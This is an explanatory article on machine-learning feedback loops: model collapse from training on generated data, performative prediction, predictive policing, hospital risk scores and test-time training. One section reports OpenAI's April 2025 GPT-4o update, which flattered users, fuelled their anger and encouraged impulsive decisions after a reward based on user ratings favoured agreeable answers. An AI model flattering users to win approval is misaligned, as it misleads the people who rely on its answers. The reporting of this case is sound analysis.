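DroidEvolver's five models vote, but voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. Two classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong only 1% of the time if their errors are independent. DroidEvolver's models all started from the same labelled apps, and malware authors try to make new apps look harmless, so the models were likely to be wrong about the same apps.

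NELL's components had more independent sources, since a web table and a sentence can support the same fact separately. But they all retrained on the same set of beliefs, so an accepted mistake could spread to every component. People corrected only a small share of NELL's millions of beliefs, though each correction could also prevent later errors caused by that belief.

The language models in the handwriting interface contained knowledge of English that the decoder's drifting signals couldn't corrupt, although the models had no evidence of what the participant meant to write. The interface used this knowledge before each update, whereas NELL's human correctors usually found errors after the program had learned from them.

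These systems did such different jobs that comparing them can't show how much of the difference in their results came from outside evidence. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Without the language model's corrections, the handwriting decoder made four times as many letter errors. In the *ADAPT* tests, Alam and colleagues also retrained the same type of neural network on true labels instead of its own. The network trained on true labels had an F1 score 24 points higher on Drebin and 12 points higher on APIGraph, even though it lacked ADAPT's other improvements.

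## What happens when a generative model trains on its own output?

NELL and the malware detectors went wrong by accepting mistaken judgments. A generative model can get worse without judging anything. The trouble starts when its products become the next model's training data:

1. A developer fits a model to real data.
2. The model produces a new dataset by random sampling.
3. The developer fits the next model to those samples, and the cycle repeats.

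Each cycle is a generation. Over many generations the loop can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. (A language model can also train on its own text within a single session.)

### Why do rare cases disappear first?

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues separate three sources of error. The first is finite sampling, since no sample matches its source exactly. The second is the limits of the model. For example, a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks, however much data there is. The third is imperfect training, which can miss the best weights even when the model could represent the data. On its own, the second error occurs only in the first generation, because the next model can represent whatever the first one produced, whereas sampling error recurs in every generation.

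*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match the results. The chance of a 2 is now zero, and no later roll can bring it back. Any given face has a 16% chance of disappearing this way in the first ten rolls.

The same thing happens to words. Imagine a very simple language model that records only how often each word occurs, and suppose every generation writes as much text as the original contained. According to Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a rare word that occurred c times in the original has vanished after k generations with a probability of about

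exp(−c · gₖ),

where gₖ is a number between 1/k and 3/k. Working this out for three words gives:

| Occurrences in the original text | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 14% |

The time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its initial frequency. Real language models do more than count words, so this exact proportion doesn't apply to them directly, but rare material in their training data is also the most likely to be lost.

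This differs from classifier collapse, where the errors are mistaken judgments, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel. In the word example, the model copies its training data perfectly, so the errors come only from chance. They still don't cancel, because a word can't return once its frequency drops to zero.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect on variety is easiest to calculate for a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ². Draw n numbers from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the centre and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new centre is the sample average x̄, and the new variance s² is the average squared distance from x̄. Distances from the true centre are slightly larger:

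average of (xᵢ − μ)² = s² + (x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of σ², and (x̄ − μ)² has an expected value of σ²/n. The expected value of s² is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Each refit repeats the loss, so after k generations

expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and under 1% after 500. These are averages over many runs, raised by a few runs that keep much more variance than the rest. The median run keeps only about 13% after 100 generations. The centre also drifts, so after 500 generations the result is typically a narrow spike about one original standard deviation from the original centre.

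Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the bias in a single fit. The expected variance then stays at σ² across generations, but the variance in individual runs still shrinks. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs with n = 100, and the spread tended to zero in every one. The average stays at σ² only because a few very wide runs balance the many narrow ones. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this version the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the growing distance comes from the drifting mean, not from the lost tails.

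Now suppose that 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation are fresh draws from the original curve, which has a variance of 1. Ignoring drift in the centre, the variance v follows the rule

new v = 0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9 × old v).

The variance stops changing between generations at 0.099 / 0.109, or about 91% of the original. Including the drift in the centre raises this to about 95%, because the gap between the real and generated centres adds variance. The centre stops drifting ever further away, but its typical error is 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for a fit to 100 real numbers.

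This arithmetic is only an illustration, but Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that a similar difference holds for a much wider class of data. A model trained repeatedly on only its own output ends with all its probability on one random point. With even a small steady inflow of real data, the model stays right on average but is noisier than real data alone.

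Fresh data can also undo damage. In the example above, a curve that had shrunk to zero variance would regain about 62% of its original variance within ten generations of training on 10% real data, again ignoring drift. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider model collapse irreversible. This holds once the real data are gone.

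### Replacing data or accumulating it

The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024, made the problem widely known. They further trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated 64 tokens to follow each 64-token block of that text, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on the artificial text and repeated the process for nine generations.

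The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real text had brought it down from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The models had still learned part of the task, but their writing deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the damage was minor.

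The models in the experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This method itself discarded unusual text, so the experiment tested more than the effect of random sampling. The researchers also tried penalising repetition, which made later models worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, challenged a different part of the set-up: each new dataset replaced the old one. On the internet, they argued, generated text piles up alongside what was there before. They compared the two arrangements in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, its noise adds to all the earlier noise, and after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise then adds 1/i² to the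 squared error, and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The benefit doesn't come only from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then keeps rising, though slowly. As multiples of the first model's error, the three cases compare as follows:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing amount of generated data | Keep everything |
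|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Their experiments mostly agreed. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were machine-made. The error rose when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules also held steady over eight generations of accumulation. In an image model trained on faces, however, the error still rose slowly. The faces kept major variation such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

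### Why do researchers disagree about the danger?

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. They describe an earlier experiment in which a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

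A model whose error stays bounded can still be much worse than one trained on real data. In the regression example, ten batches of real data would have cut the first model's error to about a tenth, whereas accumulating generated data raised it by half. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also objects that accumulation leaves a worse final model than training on real data alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given.

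Results also seem to conflict on how much real data is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that any fixed share of real data above zero is enough for a fitted bell curve to converge on the true one, even if nobody can tell the real samples from the generated ones.

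Their result depends on keeping all the old data and refitting the generator every round, so that its errors shrink as the pool grows. The bell curve with 10% fresh data never fully recovers because its old samples are discarded. A generator with a permanent flaw would keep adding the same error, however much data it produced.

Convergence can be extremely slow, too. Let a be the generated share of each new batch and N the total number of samples. Turgeman and Tirer show that the squared error of the centre shrinks in proportion to

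- 1/N if a is below one half, as fast as with real data alone
- 1/N^(2(1 − a)) if a is above one half.

In the first case, halving the squared error takes twice as much data. It takes 32 times as much when 90% of the data is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. A tiny share of real data is therefore not enough in practice, although by the theorem it would eventually be enough. Identifying the real samples matters most in this range. With a million samples, 90% to 95% of them generated, discarding the generated ones would make the squared error about 1,000 times smaller.

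Turgeman and Tirer also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which the classifier tests are based, with different shares of generated images. Models trained on any mixture that included new real images produced better pictures than the first model. With no new real images, quality never improved, but it didn't keep falling either. When generated images made up a large share of the mixture, the improvement stopped after a while. The theory for the bell curve doesn't predict this plateau.

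### What do image generators converge to?

Most modern image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. They usually stop just before the last step, where the calculation becomes unstable, so a little noise remains. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that this remaining noise is enough to make a model drift when it is repeatedly trained on its own output, even with perfect learning and unlimited samples.

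If a share r of each generation's data is real, the models converge to the mixture

r × [data blurred once] + r(1 − r) × [data blurred twice] + r(1 − r)² × [data blurred three times] + …

At r = 10%, about 35% of this mixture has gone through more than ten rounds of blurring. Fine structure disappears much faster than broad features such as the average and overall spread. As r approaches zero, the limit becomes pure noise, whereas the refitted bell curve shrank to a spike. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, without other errors, stopping closer to the final step in each generation eventually removes the accumulated blur.

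*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a generative model trains on its own output, variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, while visible quality drops quickly. The researchers started with CIFAR-10 and trained each new diffusion model only on images from the previous one. Early models made new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The datasets stayed the same size, but their images gathered into tight clusters, which made them easier to memorise. Starting with more images delayed the shift to copying, and choosing more varied images for each round slowed it.

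Simple counts can miss this kind of loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) report an experiment on clothing images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

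The web pages that developers collect to train language models increasingly include text from earlier models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026, correcting for errors in their AI-text detectors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

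The growth is uneven. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, but on 11.6% of pages from the most central ones. It was more common in English than in other languages, and on commercial sites than on government and university ones. A developer's choice of sources therefore affects how much generated text is in the training data.

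The survey's 24% can't be compared directly with the one-half threshold that Turgeman and Tirer found. Their threshold applies to each new batch of data, while the survey counted all the pages online at the time, old and new. The share among new pages is probably higher than 24%, since the overall share is still rising. However, many of the pages with AI text contain human writing that AI only edited, and people choose much of what they publish, so such a page differs from a raw model sample.

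Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts assume developers will delete all their earlier data and train only on the last model's output, which leading laboratories don't do. They do take the loss of rare material seriously. The web survey measured how much AI text is online, not its effect on models trained on it, so it can't show how large that loss is.

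## What happens when a system's decisions change the data it learns from?

A prediction that someone acts on can change the facts it is about, whereas machine-written text changes only the data that later models are trained on. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction performative because it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

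Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution of the data as D(θ), because it depends on θ, the weights of the model in use. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining:

next θ = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced returns the same weights, which means no other model fits that data better. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data its own deployment would produce. Retraining can miss the optimal model because it compares all candidates on data shaped by the current model.

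Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ. Retraining gives

next θ = 0.2 + 0.25 × current θ.

Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267.

| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
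|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, yet its error is lower, because the overstatement makes the coin more predictable. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimizes prediction error. A bank whose forecasts pushed risky borrowers into default could also have a very low error. Kabra and Patel (2024) prove in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that plain retraining can miss the optimum even when the data respond in simple ways.

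### When does retraining settle?

The coin follows a rule that also describes many other loops:

next = m + a × current.

Here m is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and a is the strength of the feedback. The rule has a fixed point at m / (1 − a), and each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by a. With m = 1 and a starting value of 0, the first few rounds look like this:

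| a | Successive values | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Swings, then settles at 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Grows ever faster |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | Swings ever wider |

Retraining settles from any starting value only if a is between −1 and 1. At −1 the value alternates between two numbers, and at 1 it grows by m each time. Predictions are self-fulfilling when a is positive, like the bank's, and self-defeating when a is negative, like a forecast of a clear road that draws so many drivers that the road jams.

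For models with many weights, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness.

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the weights change by one unit. Strong convexity is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point. If the curve is nearly flat, a small shift in the data can move the best weights a long way. Smoothness caps how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change, so a larger value means a less smooth loss. For squared error in the one-line rule, strong convexity and smoothness both equal 2, so the condition becomes that a lies between −1 and 1.

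When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1, and is wrong every time. Always predicting one half would cut the squared error by three quarters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms converge to stability, however the data respond, if their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Full retraining does not meet that requirement in this example.

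Strong feedback doesn't always drown out the truth, either. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Performative Prediction*, gives an example in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Suppose clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Then

next prediction = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current prediction,

and the only fixed point is the item's true quality. Progress is slow, since each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, and removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds. If a is above 1, the platform can add a penalty on large predictions. A penalty of size δ divides the right-hand side by 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes any positive feedback settle. The predictions then have the wrong size but still rank the items correctly.

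Hardt's basic result assumes unlimited data and requires every kind of item to keep appearing in it. The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for all items. For example, an item with m = 1 and no feedback settles at 1, while a worse item with m = 0.6 and a = 0.5 settles at 1.2. Both values converge, but the worse item ranks higher, and further retraining doesn't correct the mistake.

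### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then record the crimes they find, but only in the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
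2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their one officer to that area.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

Even if the officer finds crimes at each area's true rate and the goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, the loop doesn't learn the true rates. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the number of starting balls and early luck. With one starting ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the share ends up within about 11 percentage points of an even split roughly two times in three.

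If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, although B should get only 52% of them. But this can take a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, the ratio of A's patrols to B's halves only after the number of crimes on record in B has grown about 2,000-fold. This long-run result is therefore a poor guide to a police department's first few years.

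Larger differences between areas take effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of daily drug use in three areas of Oakland, California: 3.69 incidents in the area with the most recorded crime, 2.82 in the area with the second most, and 2.36 in an area chosen at random. Each record had a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area.

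Crimes that residents report provide fresh ground truth if people report them regardless of where the police are. Giving these reports half the weight weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. The figures below for mixed records were calculated from Ensign and colleagues' formula.

| Records in use | Patrols sent to the first area rather than the second | Patrols sent to the first area rather than the random one |
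|---|---|---|
| Patrol discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Half discoveries, half residents' reports | About 60% | About 66% |
| Share justified by the estimated rates | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The remedy is to discount discoveries that the patrols themselves made likely. Let p be the share of patrols sent to A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. The program keeps each discovery from A with probability 1 − p and each discovery from B with probability p. The records then grow at these rates:

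- A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)
- B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

If area A gets 90% of the patrols, the program discards nine in ten of the crimes that officers find there. The patrol shares then affect both areas' expected counts equally and cancel, which leaves the true ratio of the crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial system, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The allocations varied wildly between runs and missed the right proportion without the filter, but centred on it, though still noisy, when the filter was used.

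The correction accounts only for how often the police visit each area. If officers search harder in one area, or its residents report fewer crimes, the records stay biased and the correction may fail.

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. They found that the algorithm would have repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, disproportionately Black and Latino ones. But The Markup (2021) points out that the study didn't use predictions from an actual deployment, and that few independent reviews exist because the companies haven't released their raw data. PredPol has told critics that its algorithm doesn't use data on race, but the urn model shows that runaway feedback can occur without such data.

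Drug offences are also an extreme case, since they seldom have a victim who calls the police. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast property crime, which victims have more reason to report, so the feedback loop may have been weaker there. The city's police dropped the system in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland later banned predictive policing, but none of these decisions included a measurement of the feedback.

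### Risk scores that change treatment

In hospitals, a model's useful predictions can distort the data used to retrain it. If doctors save a patient whom the model flagged as at risk of dying, the record links dangerous symptoms with survival. A model retrained on such records learns to rate similar patients as fairly low-risk.

The one-line rule shows the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of dying under ordinary care, and every 10 points of predicted risk prompt extra care that lowers the real risk by 5 points. Retraining gives

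next = 40 − 0.5 × current,

which settles at about 27%. That figure is correct for patients who receive the care that a 27% prediction prompts. A doctor who took it for the risk without extra care would underestimate the danger by 13 points.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with real intensive-care records. They split the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period, and simulated its use in the next by changing some deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. In the mildest case, 5% of the model's correct alerts saved a patient.

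After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27, and the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. The first drop in specificity was larger than the average drop. Across all the retrainings, specificity averaged 0.48 instead of 0.60, or 0.41 when half the correct alerts saved a patient.

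Successful treatment may not explain the whole decline. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. But neither marking nor removing the patients whose care the model had changed restored the lost specificity, though either should help if altered records are the cause.

One model can also damage the data another learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then trained a separate model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. Preventing 18 of them lowered the second model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the loss in the published version was 8% to 15% in this scenario and 9% to 39% after one retraining in the other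 scenario.

A prediction can also come true because it leads a hospital to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive it.

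Scotland's SPARRA score predicts each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission, and family doctors can see the scores and act on them. Version 3 ran from 2013 to 2023 without any update, which avoided a retraining loop. But *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors already had access to version 3. Some patients may have avoided admission because of the old score, and the new model would then treat them as naturally low-risk.

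Retraining works well when nobody acts on the predictions. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model from 2016–2017 ranked patients correctly 87.5% of the time on records from 2018 to 2023, and retraining it every six months raised this to 89.3%. Such simulations measure the benefit of fresh data, but they leave out the harm from feedback because the predictions never reach a doctor.

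### Why is it hard to measure the feedback?

Because a live recommender's logs cover only the items it chose to show, the clearest figures on its feedback come from simulations.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system in which recommending an item raises the chance of a positive response by 20%, and not recommending it lowers the chance by 20%. The model starts out unbiased and retrains on the responses. Its error, measured against users' underlying interests, grows for about 10,000 steps and then levels off because the recommender's influence has a fixed size. By then, its predictions are about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other. The model has learned to predict what users will do after a recommendation, which is a poor guide to what interests them.

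Hardt shows that a platform can work out the strength of the feedback from two of its own retrainings if nothing else changes. Suppose the predicted watch time for a video is 10 minutes, then 14, then 16. The second change is half the first, so the feedback strength is a = 0.5. The part of the prediction that doesn't depend on the previous one is m = 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the prediction will settle at 9 / (1 − 0.5) = 18 minutes. But if viewers' tastes shift between the two updates, a platform using this calculation will mistake the shift for feedback.

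This problem is more serious in hospitals. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* explains that the better a model is at prompting effective treatment, the less accurate it appears afterwards. A hospital could hide the predictions for randomly chosen patients and compare outcomes, but this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the tool. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to work with or without the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date before they end.

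### The flattering GPT-4o update

People's reactions to a chatbot can also distort its training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

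OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't measure how much the ratings contributed on their own.

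OpenAI's checks before release partly relied on the same kind of approval. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and its results on the company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

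This case shows user approval distorting one update, but not a loop that ran many times. To show such a loop, OpenAI would have had to train further models on people's ratings of the flattering one and find that the flattery kept growing. Instead, employees noticed the problem within days and the company withdrew the update.

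## What happens when a language model updates its weights on text it has just written?

Training on users' reactions or on generated text usually happens between one version of a model and the next. Test-time training can create a feedback loop within a single session. The model writes a passage, adjusts some of its weights to fit that passage, and writes the next one with the changed weights.

### Why change the weights during use?

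Most language models use attention, a mechanism that looks back over all the earlier tokens before predicting the next one. This gives nearly perfect recall, but every new token costs more to process as the text grows. Test-time training compresses the earlier text into the weights instead, so the model can keep only recent text in its attention window. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe a method called TTT-E2E that works in three steps:

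1. The model processes a chunk of 1,024 tokens, predicting each token from the ones before it.
2. The program works out which small change to the weights would have improved those predictions, and makes it.
3. The model moves on to the next chunk with the new weights. Its attention window covers only the last 8,192 tokens.

The updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and fixed layers beside them preserve what the model learned earlier. Before release, the developers also train the starting weights to work well after such updates.

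With 128K tokens of text, a model with 3 billion weights ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted the text slightly better. But it lost exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in a text of that length, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

Interest in updating a model's weights during use is growing, and Chen and colleagues found 87 papers on the subject. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the existing weights of an ordinary 4-billion-weight model, which avoids training a new model from scratch.

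A model that updates its weights during use can train on text from a user or a book, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes its training targets from the prompt. A feedback loop forms when the model also trains on what it writes, as TTT-E2E does whenever its own text fills a chunk. Tandon and colleagues tested this only briefly. They gave the model 8K tokens from a book and had it write another 8K, which allows at most eight updates on its own text. When scored by a second language model, the result was more predictable than text from a full-attention model, and about 20 samples looked reasonable to the researchers.

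An earlier method, Temp-Lora, added a small set of temporary weights to the model, trained them on the text generated so far, and discarded them at the end. *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity* (Wang, DM and Cai, 2024) reported that this lowered perplexity by about 13% late in very long novels and more than doubled a standard score for English-to-Chinese translation. But the novel test scored the model on the books' real text, and the translation test gave it a new passage to translate at every step. Neither result shows what happens when a model learns from its own text for a long time without interruption.

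### A stream of 128K tokens

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, ran that longer test. They measured the damage by negative log-likelihood, a loss equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 5% gives 3.00 nats. Researchers average this loss over a whole text. Perplexity, which Shumailov and colleagues used in their Wikipedia experiment, is e raised to the average loss.

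Each stream began with 8K tokens from a book in PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The model then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and updated its weights after each one. At 15 points, the researchers paused the stream and measured the model's loss on later passages from the same book. They restored the model's earlier state after each measurement, so it couldn't learn from the test passages.

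A second run started from the same weights and the same opening. It also wrote 105 chunks and kept its own recent text in the attention window, but it discarded the update after every generated chunk. The harm from keeping the updates is

added loss = (last loss − first loss, updates kept) − (last loss − first loss, updates discarded).

The smallest model's loss rose from 3.35 nats to 6.39 with the updates kept and to 3.38 with them discarded. Keeping the updates therefore added 3.01 nats of loss, so on a geometric average the model gave the right token about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have given. The table includes Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model that Luo and colleagues updated with Adam, a standard training method.

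| Model | Added loss on real text (nats) | Fall in the probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E, 125 million weights | 3.01 | 20-fold |
| TTT-E2E, 760 million | 6.00 | 400-fold |
| TTT-E2E, 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5-fold |
| Qwen3-4B, higher learning rate | 1.231 | 3.4-fold |
| Qwen3-4B, a tenth of that rate | 0.026 | No clear change |

The same update rules helped when the text was real. On eleven fixed streams of book text, updating lowered the smallest model's loss by 0.034 nats. It lowered Qwen3-4B's loss by 0.168 nats at the higher learning rate, so the model could still learn something useful at that rate. These reductions are small compared with the increases in loss in the table.

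The damage also took time to appear. The two runs stayed close together over the first 8K generated tokens, the length that Tandon and colleagues had checked. Short tests of image classifiers missed later failures in the same way.

### Why doesn't the model just stay where it is?

Training a model on its own samples might seem to change nothing on average, because the model already gives each token the probability with which it occurs. Luo and colleagues show that this is true for one idealised step. Suppose the model picks token x with probability p(x), and the update follows the slope of ln p(x) with respect to the weights, written ∇. The average update is then proportional to

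Σ p(x) ∇ ln p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates from different possible tokens cancel out on average. But the models in the main experiment used a common setting and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. With this setting, the average update raises the total probability of those tokens and lowers that of the rest.

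This explains only part of the damage. When the smallest model sampled from every token, the gap after 128K tokens was 1.45 nats instead of 3.01, but the loss was still rising steeply. Raising the cut-off from 95% to 99% didn't help, as the gap was 3.35 nats. The calculation also assumes a tiny step and a fixed preceding text, but the real updates were larger and each one changed the text that followed.

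### Is machine-written text the problem?

Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model write every chunk while a separate copy trained on the results. The learner still updated after every machine-written chunk, but its updates could no longer affect the text that came next. Its added loss was only 0.052 nats at 125 million weights and 0.073 at 760 million. This separation removed more than 98% of the harm at both sizes, so neither the machine origin of the text nor the number of updates can explain the harm by itself.

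A further test on eight books rules out the explanation that the model fails because its weights move too far from where they started. The distances below are percentages of the size of the starting weights.

| What the smallest model learned from after the opening | Final loss on real text (nats) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 6.51 | 0.86% |
| A frozen model's text | 3.75 | 1.39% |
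| Real text | 3.32 | 1.76% |
| Nothing | 3.68 | 0.50% |

Of the three models that kept learning, the one in the closed loop, which trained on text it had just written, ended up by far the worst, even though its weights changed the least. Its text had become almost entirely repetitive, so each chunk probably left little for the next update to correct. The model that trained on real text improved, and its weights changed twice as much, although some of its advantage may come from having real text in its attention window.

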